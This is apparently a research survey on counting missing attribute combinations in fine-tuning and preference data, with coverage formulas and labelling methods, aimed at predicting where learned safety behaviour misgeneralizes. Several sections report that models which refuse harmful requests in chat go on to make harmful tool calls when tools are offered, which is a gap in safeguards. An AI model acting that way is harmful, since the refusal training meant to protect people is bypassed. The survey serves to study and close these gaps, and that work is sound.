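# Measuring missing attribute combinations in fine-tuning and preference data to predict misgeneralization

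## What a missing combination is and why it might matter

A language model first learns to predict how a text continues. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on data that shows how an assistant should behave, mostly example conversations and comparisons between answers. No matter how large this dataset is, it covers only some of the situations the assistant will meet in use. One way to describe the gaps is to sort the examples by properties such as topic, language, output format and access to tools, and then list the combinations that have no example. Engineers already audit driving data this way. Whether developers can use such a list to predict where a language model's learned behavior will go wrong is an open question.

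Take a developer who collects safety data in two batches. In one, a user types a harmful request into an ordinary chat window, for instance for a message that would trick bank customers into giving up their passwords, and the assistant declines. In the other batch the assistant has tools, meaning software functions that it can call to send an email, look up a record or make a payment. Every task in this batch is harmless, and the assistant does what the user asks. With a supply of ordinary harmless chat added, the data fill three boxes out of four:

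| | Chat only | Tools available |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | assistant answers | assistant does the task |
| Harmful request | assistant refuses | no examples |

Suppose a user then asks the finished assistant, with the email tool switched on, to send the password message to two hundred bank customers. The developer meant to teach the assistant to refuse harmful requests, but the training examples are equally consistent with a rule of refusing harmful requests in chat and completing every task that comes with tools. A model that has learned the second rule misgeneralizes, meaning that its behavior on new inputs agrees with the training examples but not with what the developer meant to teach.

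The case is only slightly simplified. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all the harmlessness training for Anthropic's Claude 4 took place in chats without tool calls. Failures in the empty box are also easy to find in finished models. For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, with each harmful request in a chat version and in versions that offered tools. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10 percent (for Command R 7B) and 52 percent (for Qwen3-14B) led to a tool call that broke a safety rule when tools were available and the prompt applied no special pressure. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points across eight models when the request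 moved from conversation to tool action. Determining whether missing training examples are the reason would require a count of what each model's training data contained.

### How post-training teaches behavior

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the answers it should give. Training raises the probability of those answers, so the model learns by imitation. But good answers are expensive to write, and there is rarely one correct text for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

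A preference comparison records such a judgment: a prompt, two answers, and a mark on the better one. In an example that Liu and colleagues use, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model names Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, and this answer wins. Developers can use thousands of such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score. The usual assumption links scores to judgments by

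$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means a chance of about 88 percent. Reinforcement learning then has the assistant write answers of its own and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. A comparison between two refusals, one curt and one polite, therefore says something about manners and almost nothing about when to refuse.

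Direct preference optimization does not use a separate reward model. For each answer, it takes the log-probability under the model being trained and subtracts the log-probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. This difference, times a constant, replaces the score in the formula, and training increases it for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Refusal training uses these same methods. The developer supplies harmful requests with demonstrations of declining them, or with comparisons in which the refusal is preferred. The data also need harmless requests, including some that look alarming, or the model may over-refuse, for example by declining a question about killing a computer process. Some developers now train the model to give whatever part of an answer is safe, rather than either comply fully or refuse. This finer-grained behavior can go wrong in more ways in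 settings that the examples never show.

### Attributes, levels and gaps

An attribute is a property used to sort examples, such as language, and a level is one of its values, such as Swahili. A combination is a set of levels of different attributes that occur together. "Harmful request, tools available" is a two-way combination, and adding "in Swahili" makes it three-way. Attributes can describe the answer as well as the prompt. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) includes both inputs and outputs among its factors. On that view, a dataset might lack the combination "refusal in Swahili" even if it has plenty of refusals and plenty of Swahili.

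Coverage is the share of the possible or relevant combinations that a dataset contains. Analysts usually work with combinations of only a few attributes because the number of full combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with four levels each allow 1,048,576 full combinations but only 720 pairs of levels from different attributes, and each example covers 45 of those pairs.

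A gap is a combination of attributes that could occur in use but has no examples in the training data, or fewer than a stated minimum. Combinations that can't occur are not gaps. For example, a user can't change their mind in a later message if the conversation has only one.

A missing combination is easy to confuse with a missing level. In the opening example, the data contain many harmful requests and many examples with tools, but none with both, so only the combination is missing. If the data contain no Swahili at all, a whole level of the language attribute is missing, and every combination that includes Swahili is empty too. In the ten-attribute case, that one omission produces 36 empty pairs. An analyst who reports them as 36 separate gaps makes one problem look like many and has probably misjudged how serious it is.

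An experiment on image generators gives some idea of how a missing combination differs from a missing level. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to draw simple shapes with specified attributes, and chose which combinations the models saw. Every level appeared somewhere in training, so a held-out combination tested only a new pairing. When trained on three quarters of the combinations of size and position, the models drew the right size in 99.7 percent of cases for unseen pairings, but in only 21.8 percent when the requested size was outside the training range. For position and rotation, the angle was correct in 100 percent of new pairings and in none of the cases where the angle was out of range. But when the request specified shape and number of objects, only 10 percent of the shapes in new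 pairings were correct at the same coverage, and in most samples the objects touched and merged. Size and angle are also numbers on a scale, so these results are only loosely comparable to the effect of a missing language.

A missing combination also differs from a thin one, which has a few examples where others have thousands. With the total number of images fixed, Sethi and colleagues found that more distinct combinations with fewer images each gave better results on unseen pairings of color and shape, while more images per combination gave no consistent gain. A few examples can apparently provide much of the benefit of a large number. Similarly, in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) raised success on unseen combinations of instructions from 0.4 to 54.7 percent by further training on one demonstration per task. If the same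 held for conversations, the difference between zero examples and five would matter far more than the difference between five and five hundred, and a count with a high minimum would flag many combinations that cause no problem.

Research on shifts between training and use makes similar distinctions. *Change is Hard* (2023) separates attributes that are rare in training from attributes that are absent, and both from spurious correlation, a link between an incidental attribute and a behavior that holds in the training data but not beyond it. The opening example contains a spurious correlation as well as a gap. Because the box is empty, the assistant complies in every training example where tools are present.

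Models don't inevitably fail in a gap. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested a case close to the opening example. They fine-tuned seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, with no tool calls, then tested them on 296 other harmful requests with a web-retrieval tool available. In three models, harmful tool calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, and those models still used the tool on at least 94.9 percent of harmless requests. Refusal had spread to a setting absent from the new data. Training damaged ordinary tool use in the other four models, so their results are little evidence either way, and with one training run per model, this is pilot evidence. Tools were also a missing level only in the fine-tuning set; the models had plainly learned to use them earlier, so what counts as a gap depends on which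 stages of training are included.

### Where the idea comes from

Counting combinations comes from software testing. Between 1999 and 2004, researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, studied what triggers software failures. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most failures, and nearly all involved six or fewer. A program might fail only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, so testing each condition separately can miss the fault. Testers therefore try every combination of a few factors, rather than every combination of all of them. Driving researchers adopted this approach. In *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018) proposed checking whether training images contain every pair of conditions such as weather, road surface and road shape. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* describes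 a fatal crash that required four factors at once: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) plans new recordings by comparing the conditions a vehicle should handle with those already recorded. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) used the counts to compare two datasets, as a way to predict how a model trained on one would perform on the other.

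A combination missing from training data may cause a fault, whereas one missing from a software test leaves an existing fault undiscovered. The gap in training data may also do no harm, because models can sometimes work out the new case from its parts. This ability is studied separately as compositional generalization, which *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes as predicting unknown combinations of known concepts, and as an open challenge. Wang and colleagues connect this research with software testing in an experiment on a robot that had to pick up one of four objects, place it in one of four containers and press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. Training on 16 tasks, chosen to include every pair of choices exactly once, gave 78.2 percent success on the tasks left out, against 78.6 percent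 overall for training on all 64. When the training set covered only some of the pairs, the robot generally did better on a left-out task the more of its pairs it had seen. The same pattern would be welcome in conversations but may not hold there, because the robot's three choices were independent of one another, while whether a request is harmful often depends on the details around it.

### Three claims that can fail separately

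The proposal that gaps in post-training data predict misgeneralization bundles together three claims:

1. Labellers can measure combinations reliably.
2. Gaps predict failures better than chance.
3. Gaps add something that simpler or rival predictors lack.

No published study appears to have counted the attribute combinations in a complete post-training set and checked whether the missing ones predict the finished model's failures. Existing studies each address only some of the claims, and much of the evidence comes from images or small artificial tasks.

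Unreliable measurement could undermine the other two. Cheng and colleagues assume that someone has already labelled every image by weather and road type, which is reasonable for an attribute like rain. But two careful people may disagree about whether a chemistry question is harmful, and a combination that is missing under one person's labels can be present under the other's. A gap can also disappear when an analyst merges Swahili and Zulu into a single language category.

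Missing combinations can predict failures better than chance only if the model fails more often on them than on covered combinations. The natural test is to try the trained model on many combinations, some covered by the training data and some not. A common score is AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen non-failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It counts against the claim that missing combinations predict failures when a model behaves correctly on a missing combination, as three of the models that Nawal and colleagues trained did, or misbehaves on a combination with many examples.

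Missing combinations could predict a model's failures well and still add nothing to a simpler rule. Suppose a model handles Swahili badly everywhere because its pretraining data contained little Swahili. Missing combinations that involve Swahili will then match its failures, but one could predict the same failures without counting combinations, by expecting the model to do badly on any Swahili prompt. A missing combination such as "harmful request, tools available" is informative only if the model fails there more often than its general records on harmful requests and with tools would predict. Developers could also look for failures by running the finished model on a few hundred test prompts, but they can list missing combinations before paying for the training run.

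## Labelling conversations and comparisons with attributes

Analysts can count attribute combinations in a post-training dataset only after every conversation has a level for each attribute. Some levels are already in the record, such as the number of turns or whether the assistant had an email tool. Others require judgment, such as whether a request is harmful or whether an answer was a refusal or only a hedge. Because datasets can run to a million examples, analysts leave most of these judgments to language models or statistical methods.

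Preference comparisons also require deciding what to label, since the prompt and each answer have their own attributes. An analyst who labels only the prompts would count the box "harmful request in Swahili" as filled even if every pair in it consisted of two refusals, which, as noted earlier, teach almost nothing about when to refuse.

### A fixed list of attributes

The most direct method is to give a language model a schema, which is a written list of attributes and their permitted levels, and have it fill in the list for each example. Each conversation becomes a row in a table, so combinations are easy to count.

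*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) labels the conversations in two open fine-tuning sets, Tulu-3-SFT-Mix with 0.94 million examples and SmolTalk with about 1.1 million. The model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct sorted each conversation into one of twelve task categories and rated properties such as difficulty, while the number of turns came from the conversation itself. Labelling failed for fewer than 3 percent of examples.

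Math makes up 36 percent of Tulu, and 5 percent of its conversations have more than one turn. If the two attributes were independent, Tulu would contain about 17,000 multi-turn math conversations, but the labels show almost none. Other combinations must be rare because the attribute values in them are rare. Tulu is 95 percent English and 97 percent safe, so under the same assumption only about 1,400 conversations would be both non-English and unsafe, spread over every other language and every kind of harm. Djuhera and colleagues showed that labelling at this scale is practical, but they used their labels to select better training data and did not check whether models fail on the rare combinations.

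A similar schema works for comparisons, but the label for which answer is better can also be wrong. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, labelled five open preference sets and scored the answers with a separate reward model. In four of the sets, the chosen answer got the higher score in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. The reward model also makes mistakes, so the other 20 to 30 percent are not necessarily mislabelled. Still, an attribute combination with ten apparent preferences for refusal may have fewer real ones.

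Some schemas describe the reasons for a choice. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o infers from a prompt and its chosen and rejected answers why the chosen one was preferred. It picks one of five options in each of five areas, such as tone and harmlessness, which allows 3,125 combinations. These labels are guesses about the annotators' reasons, and any error in the original choice carries over into them.

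### A schema for safety comparisons

Lyu and Rahmani (2026) provide the most closely checked example of a fixed schema in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*. In their method, Symbolic Preference Labeling, a language model only assigns attributes, and written rules turn those attributes into a preference. Anyone can then trace a preference back to its labels, whereas the common practice of having a language model judge which of two answers is better may leave no record of how the model interpreted the request.

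The schema has one attribute with ten levels, the topic: eight sensitive subjects such as self-harm and privacy, a level for everyday subjects, and one for borderline subjects that fit nowhere else, such as gambling. Nine more attributes are yes/no questions. Five concern the prompt: whether the user frames the request as study, history or fiction, whether they want a specific method, and whether they want ordered steps. The other four concern the answer: whether it refuses, gives useful information, includes warnings, or points to help such as a crisis line. Together they allow

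$$10 \times 2^9 = 5{,}120$$

full combinations, which Lyu and Rahmani call assignments.

Eight rules map these assignments to five verdicts. Refusing an everyday request is an unjustified refusal. If the topic is sensitive and the user wants a method, refusing is justified and answering is harmful, even when the user wants it for a novel. The verdicts are ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The answer with the better verdict is preferred. If the verdicts tie, or no rule applies to one of the answers, the pair is dropped.

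Because the schema is finite, a computer can check the rules completely. Lyu and Rahmani used a solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, to check all 25 pairs of rules with different verdicts. In no pair can both rules apply to the same assignment. But 476 of the 5,120 assignments fall under no rule. Of these, 384 have a borderline topic, and the other 92 are answers or refusals to plain questions about sensitive subjects. "Is chlorine gas dangerous?" would be one such question, because the topic is chemistry, curiosity alone does not count as study, and the user isn't asking how to do anything.

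The effect on coverage is larger than one would expect from 476 out of 5,120. For the chlorine question, the rules can only give a verdict of partial compliance, which applies to answers that neither refuse nor inform. Two such answers tie, and any other answer gets no verdict, so no comparison about this question can enter the training set. The same is true of every borderline topic. The labelling method creates this gap, so collecting more prompts would not fill it.

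Lyu and Rahmani also compared the language model's prompt labels with those of six people on 200 prompts, using the most common human label as the reference. The last column shows agreement among the people as a kappa score, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Prompt attribute | Model matches reference | Wrong "yes" | Wrong "no" | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
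| Topic | 78.6% | – | – | 0.83 |
| Framed as study | 78.5% | 36 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Framed as history | 96.9% | 6 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Framed as fiction | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Wants a specific method | 93.7% | 9 | 2 | 0.46 |
| Wants ordered steps | 76.4% | 43 | 0 | 0.45 |

The topic score is probably too low, since the human labellers could choose from only four topics, and 30 of the 40 mismatches involve other topics. The perfect score for fiction is based on 12 fictional prompts. The errors on study and ordered steps are more serious because nearly all of them go in one direction. The model labelled 73 prompts as requesting ordered steps, but only 30 of those have that label in the reference. For study, people agreed so little that there may be no correct label. Nobody checked the four answer attributes, which include refusal.

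The model produced no labels for eight of the 200 prompts, all of them among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. Instead of filling in the form, it declined to provide self-harm content and encouraged the user to seek help, as it might with a person in crisis. It labelled all 19 harmless prompts about self-harm. The failure rate was therefore 4 percent overall but 36 percent for harmful prompts about self-harm, one of the combinations that a safety developer would most want to count.

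Labels can also depend on text that shouldn't affect them. In an earlier version of the method, the model labelled the prompt again each time it read a new answer. In 291 of 481 pairs, it gave the same prompt different attributes depending on the answer, and in 187 of those even the topic changed. Lyu and Rahmani now label each prompt once, without any answer, and reuse the result, which makes the labels consistent but not necessarily correct. Of the 465 pairs that remained, 65 ended up with the opposite answer preferred.

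The choice of labelling model also affects the labels. Lyu and Rahmani had three language models label another 2,572 prompts with the same instructions, and all three agreed on all six prompt attributes for only 26 percent of them. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct marked 1,382 prompts as framed as study, while Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 marked 276. Two analysts who each used a different one of these models on the same dataset could report very different gaps.

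Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B-it on the 465 pairs five times by direct preference optimization, then tested it on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and on 655 toxic prompts. Average refusals of the harmless prompts fell modestly, from 45.2 to 40.8 percent, and refusals of the toxic prompts fell slightly, from 86.1 to 85.0 percent. Training on the same pairs with the older labels left refusals of harmless prompts 3 percentage points higher than training with the new labels. The measure of refusals is crude because it searches the start of each answer for phrases such as "I can't", and it does not assess how good the other answers were. The experiment shows that attribute labels can affect a model's behavior when developers build preferences from them, but it does not test whether missing combinations predict failures.

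### Open tags

With a fixed schema, analysts must know in advance which attributes they want. The alternative is to let a language model describe each example in its own words and clean up the labels afterwards. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to tag the user requests in a collection of open fine-tuning sets in *#InsTag*. ChatGPT produced more than 100,000 different tags, many of them variants such as "information_retrieval" and "information retrieve".

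Lu and colleagues cleaned up the tags in four steps. Dropping tags with fewer than 20 uses left 8,541, unifying the spelling left 7,157, and merging tags with similar meanings left 6,587. Finally, they grouped tags that almost always came with another tag, such as "for loop" and "loop", and treated each group as a single tag.

The tags that remained were mostly accurate. GPT-4 judged all the tags on a request to be correct in 96.1 percent of sampled cases, and judged the meaning of a tag to be stable across requests in 86.6 percent. Three people checked 40 cases and approved all of them by majority vote. But these checks cover the tags that ChatGPT assigned, and a gap analysis depends just as much on the tags it left out. A missing tag may only mean that ChatGPT did not mention the property, whereas a fixed schema records an explicit "no" when a property is judged absent.

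The clean-up causes a bigger problem for anyone looking for gaps. An attribute with 19 examples disappears, along with every gap that involves it. Merging tags that occur together can be worse. Suppose a tagger marked every tool conversation in the previous section's opening example as both "tool use" and "harmless task". The last step would merge the two tags, because in these data one always comes with the other. The analyst could then no longer find the empty box, which is tool conversations with harmful tasks. The clean-up was not a flaw for Lu and colleagues' purpose, which was to measure how varied and complex the requests were.

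Even without this loss, 6,587 tags form 21.7 million possible pairs. Most pairs would have no examples for uninteresting reasons, such as no user having asked for a sonnet about database indexing. Some methods still use free-text attributes, including SURF and TURF, which trace unwanted model behaviour to training data and are described in a later section.

### Features learned from embeddings and activations

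Analysts can also have an algorithm find the attributes and name them afterwards. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from about four features out of a fixed set of 32. A language model read pairs in which a feature was strong and wrote a description of it, such as "uses emojis". A second model tested the description by applying it to 300 new pairs, and Movva and colleagues dropped features that did not match their descriptions.

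A comparison dataset can only measure preferences between the kinds of answers it pairs, whatever preferences its annotators express. If every pair consists of two secular answers or two traditional ones, the votes can't show which kind people prefer. This gap is specific to comparisons and arises before any annotator sees the data. Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and the answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differed more in content.

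Movva and colleagues measured expressed preferences by estimating how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. Preferences about refusals and tone differ between datasets. On LMArena, a site where the public votes on models' answers, refusing lowers the chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of these votes favor an unsafe answer over a correct refusal. In HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless behavior, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers the chance by 14 points. Reddit users reward informality and jokes, which annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM mark down. PRISM's annotators also dislike it when a model declines to give any opinion on a controversial topic.

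A developer who mixed LMArena with HH-RLHF would have plenty of comparisons between refusing and complying with a harmful request. That combination would look well covered, but many of the comparisons would favor opposite behaviors. To notice this, an analyst needs to label which behavior won as well as which behaviors appeared. Movva and colleagues also found that such labels can matter in training. When they reversed the votes in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the accuracy of a reward model trained on the data rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent on a safety test where guessing gives 25 percent.

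In a subtler case, answers in Community Alignment that stress sustainability lose 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model might instead learn that sustainability is bad, and apply this to questions where it matters. The spurious correlation survives because the data lacks examples in which sustainability is relevant and the answer that mentions it wins.

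These learned features predict annotators' choices with an AUROC of 0.672, against 0.766 for an ordinary reward model, so they miss part of what drives the votes. A short description also rarely captures all of a feature. Movva and colleagues embedded only the answers, because adding the prompt did not improve prediction. Features learned this way could easily miss a combination such as "harmful request, tools available", which is a property of the prompt.

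Activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a text, are another source of features. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, ran about 100 harmful prompts through a model and recorded the activations in its middle layers. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which data vary most, gave them 64 directions, which they treat as safety concepts. The score of a new prompt $x$ on concept $j$ is

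$$f_j(x) = v_j^{\top}\big(h(x) - \mu_0\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the prompt's activation, $\mu_0$ is the average activation over the harmful prompts, and $v_j$ is the direction. A pair of concepts counts as covered if at least one prompt scores above a threshold on both. Pairwise concept coverage is the covered share of all pairs, of which 64 concepts make 2,016.

This is close to counting two-way combinations, but Wei and colleagues use it to grade test suites, the sets of harmful prompts developers use to probe a finished model. It works sensibly for that purpose, since adding harmless prompts to a suite raised pairwise coverage by 0.4 percent on average, while adding the same number of harmful ones raised it by 6 percent. An analyst could apply the same formula to training prompts, but a covered pair would then show only that such prompts were present, not whether the assistant refused them.

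One weakness is that the same threshold can give very different coverage in different models. Ordinary suites from one benchmark covered 45 percent of pairs in Vicuna, 48 percent in Llama 2 and nearly all of them in Qwen 2.5, where no gap was left to find. Wei and colleagues offer a version that sets thresholds automatically. The concepts also have no names, so if directions 17 and 40 never occur together, a developer knows that something is missing but not what kind of conversation to write.

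### How label errors fill empty boxes

Labelling errors affect rare combinations far more than common ones. Suppose that 5,000 conversations have attribute A and that none of them has B. If the labeller wrongly assigns B to 1 percent of conversations without it, the empty combination appears to contain 50 examples. In general,

$$\text{apparent count} = d \cdot t + e \cdot (n - t)$$

where $n$ is the number of conversations with A, $t$ is the number that truly have B as well, $d$ is the share of those that the labeller detects, and $e$ is the share of the others that it marks wrongly. With $t = 0$ the first term vanishes, and the whole count consists of errors. A labeller can be 99 percent accurate and still hide the gap. Conversations that have B but wrongly get the label A would raise the count further.

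Subtracting the expected errors does not reliably show whether a combination is empty. If the error rate is somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, between 25 and 75 of the examples should be false, so an apparent count of 50 could include no real examples or 25. The experiments on images and robots in the previous section suggested that the first few examples of a combination may provide most of the benefit. If so, the difference between zero and 25 real examples matters most, and the labels are too noisy to detect it. Raising the minimum count to 100 would flag the empty combination, but would also flag combinations with a few dozen real examples that may cause no trouble. Having someone read the 50 conversations is less work, because there are so few of them.

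The opposite error, missing real examples, is less likely to create a false gap. If a combination has five real examples and the labeller has a 20 percent chance of missing each, the chance of missing all five is about 1 in 3,000. The labeller can't miss more examples than exist, while the number of false examples grows with the size of the dataset. But this calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and the self-harm prompts show that a labeller can fail repeatedly on the same kind of example. Up to 3 percent of Tulu, or about 28,000 conversations, has no labels for a similar reason. An analyst should check the examples that the labeller could not process before declaring a combination absent.

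An error rate of 1 percent is also optimistic for attributes that take judgment. In Lyu and Rahmani's comparison with human raters, the model wrongly found a request for ordered steps in 43 (28 percent) of the 152 prompts without one. At that rate, a combination with no real examples among 5,000 conversations would appear to have about 1,400. Their sample contained many difficult prompts, and the raters often disagreed, so the rate on ordinary data may well be lower. Even so, a count of an attribute like this one means very little without a human check.

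### Attributes that nobody listed

Even perfect labels describe only the attributes chosen for labelling. Lyu and Rahmani wrote their schema by hand. Lu and colleagues used ChatGPT to choose the attributes, and Movva and colleagues used an embedding model and an autoencoder. In Wei and colleagues' method, the attributes depend on the harmful prompts used to find the directions.

A short list of attributes leaves out much of the variation between texts. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model give reasons for choosing one option over another and condense them into named dimensions. For chatbot answers, 15 such dimensions captured about 6 percent of the variation between embeddings. The best 15 directions of any kind, named or not, would capture about seven times as much. Much of the remaining variation may be in wording that affects no one's choice.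 Movva and colleagues' features recovered about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing, so a short list can be better at predicting votes than at describing texts. Neither figure shows whether the omitted attributes matter for misgeneralization, which can depend on a single attribute, as it did in an image-recognition experiment described in a later section.

Lyu and Rahmani's schema has no attribute for tools, language or number of turns. In principle, a developer could fill all 5,120 of its boxes with English chat and report full coverage, even if the training data contained no harmful requests with tools available. Adding a yes/no attribute for tools would double the number of boxes and reveal the gap, but a developer would have to suspect that tools matter before adding it.

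Learned features can reveal attributes that nobody thought of, as they did with sustainability. However, an algorithm can learn a feature only from differences in its data. If every training conversation is a plain chat, it won't learn a feature for tool use. The analyst would have to find that attribute elsewhere, such as in records of how people use the finished assistant.

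## Counting combinations and finding the gaps

Once every conversation has its labels, finding the gaps is mostly arithmetic. The choice of formula still matters, because the same data can look complete under one formula and half empty under another. A training set of four examples is enough to show this:

| Example | Topic | Format | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weapons | chat | English |
| 2 | medicine | chat | Swahili |
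| 3 | cooking | tool call | English |
| 4 | cooking | code | English |

Topic and format have three levels each, and language has two. All eight levels appear, so a developer who checks one attribute at a time will find nothing missing.

### Coverage of pairs and triples

The usual measure, t-way coverage, looks at combinations of t levels at a time. Cody and colleagues write it as

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

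where $D^t$ is the set of t-way combinations in the dataset $D$, $U^t$ is the set of all possible ones, and the bars stand for the number of items in a set.

Topic and format make 9 possible pairs, topic and language make 6, and format and language make 6, for a total of 21. The first three examples each add three new pairs. The fourth adds only two, because the third already paired cooking with English, so two-way coverage is 11/21, or 52 percent. One-way coverage is 100 percent and three-way coverage is 4/18, or 22 percent, so a coverage figure means little without its t.

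An overall figure also doesn't show where the gaps are. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than ten measures from software testing, including one that calculates coverage separately for each set of attributes. The small dataset contains 4 of the 9 possible pairs for topic and format, 3 of 6 for topic and language, and 4 of 6 for format and language. A developer with time to fix only one of these would choose topic and format, which has the lowest coverage.

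Software testers can choose t using records of past faults. In the studies that Qin and colleagues cite, a single parameter triggered 29 to 82 percent of faults, pairs triggered 6 to 47 percent, triples 2 to 19 percent, and combinations of four 1 to 7 percent. Qin and colleagues also compared 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects and found t-way coverage to be a valid predictor of how well a suite detects faults. That result concerns revealing existing faults rather than causing new ones. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that earlier uses of combinatorial methods in deep learning aimed to diversify tests rather than predict how combinations affect a model. Nobody appears to have compiled similar fault records for language models, so analysts of post-training data have to choose t without them.

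The result also depends on how the analyst defines the attributes. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) shows this for models that answer questions about images. If image version and text version are the two attributes, two-way coverage requires testing every image version with every text version. If the analyst splits each version into a family and a level, a smaller set of tests can achieve two-way coverage, but that coverage guarantees less. In the small dataset, "tool call" and "code" are levels of the same attribute, so a tool call that runs code has no box. Making them two yes/no attributes would create that box and show that it is empty.

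### Comparing the training data with use

Many possible combinations never come up in practice. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore compare two datasets with each other instead of comparing one with everything possible. For a training set $S$ and a set of requests from actual use $T$, set difference coverage is

$$SDCC^t(T, S) = \frac{|T^t \setminus S^t|}{|T^t|}$$

where $T^t \setminus S^t$ is the set of combinations that occur in use but not in training. Despite the name, it measures what is missing, so 0 is the best score and 1 the worst.

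Suppose someone sends a weapons request in English to an assistant that can make tool calls. The request contains three pairs of attributes. The training data include weapons with English and tool call with English, but not weapons with tool call, so the score is 1/3. The score for triples is 1, because the request's only triple is missing from the data. Swapping the two datasets changes the pair score to 9/11, because 9 of the 11 pairs in the training data don't occur in the request.

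Cody and colleagues use this measure to answer an objection to coverage in machine learning. Critics had argued that natural inputs are only a tiny part of the space of possible combinations, so covering that space reveals little about ordinary errors. A comparison with real inputs excludes the artificial combinations. However, it requires records of use, which don't exist before release. Developers can use logs from an earlier model instead, but people may use a model with new tools differently.

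Set difference coverage also ignores how often a combination occurs. Suppose 990 of 1,000 requests are for cooking code in English and 10 are the weapons request above. Together they contain six different pairs, and the training data lack one, so the score is 1/6. Swapping the two counts would leave the score at 1/6 but raise the share of requests containing the missing pair from 1 percent to 99 percent. Counting the share of requests with at least one missing combination avoids this problem, and Cody and colleagues sorted test images by whether they had a missing combination in a rotated-digit experiment. Researchers who study language tasks often compare frequencies directly, using a measure called compound divergence. Later sections cover both the experiment and this measure.

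### Weighted coverage and driving standards

All the formulas so far treat every combination as equally important and ask for only one example of each. For driving data, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, devised a version with weights. Engineers give every level a weight, and the number of examples that a combination needs is usually the product of the weights of its levels. Written more simply than in the original, k-projection coverage is

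$$\text{cov}_k = \frac{\sum_c \min(n_c, w_c)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

where the sums run over all possible combinations $c$ of $k$ levels, $n_c$ is the number of examples of $c$ in the data, and $w_c$ is the number it needs. The letter $k$ plays the part of t, and "projection" means looking at only $k$ attributes at a time. Examples beyond the required number earn nothing, so a thousand extra photos of a sunny motorway can't make up for a missing photo of a muddy bend.

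If every weight is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary t-way coverage. In their work on dependability metrics, Cheng and colleagues give an example of this case with three kinds of weather, three road surfaces and two road shapes, which again make 21 pairs. Photos of a sunny, straight stone road and a rainy, curvy tarmac road together cover 6 of the 21. Adding a photo of a cloudy, curvy mud road raises this to 9, since all three of its pairs are new.

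Suppose the developer of the small conversation dataset gives weapons a weight of 3 and everything else a weight of 1. Each of the five pairs that involve weapons then needs three examples, and the other 16 need one each, so the denominator is 31. Coverage falls from 11/21 to 11/31, or 35 percent, with no change in the data. The weights make a judgment about risk explicit, but someone has to choose them. Because the weights multiply, the requirements also grow quickly. If Swahili had a weight of 3 as well, weapons requests in Swahili would need nine examples.

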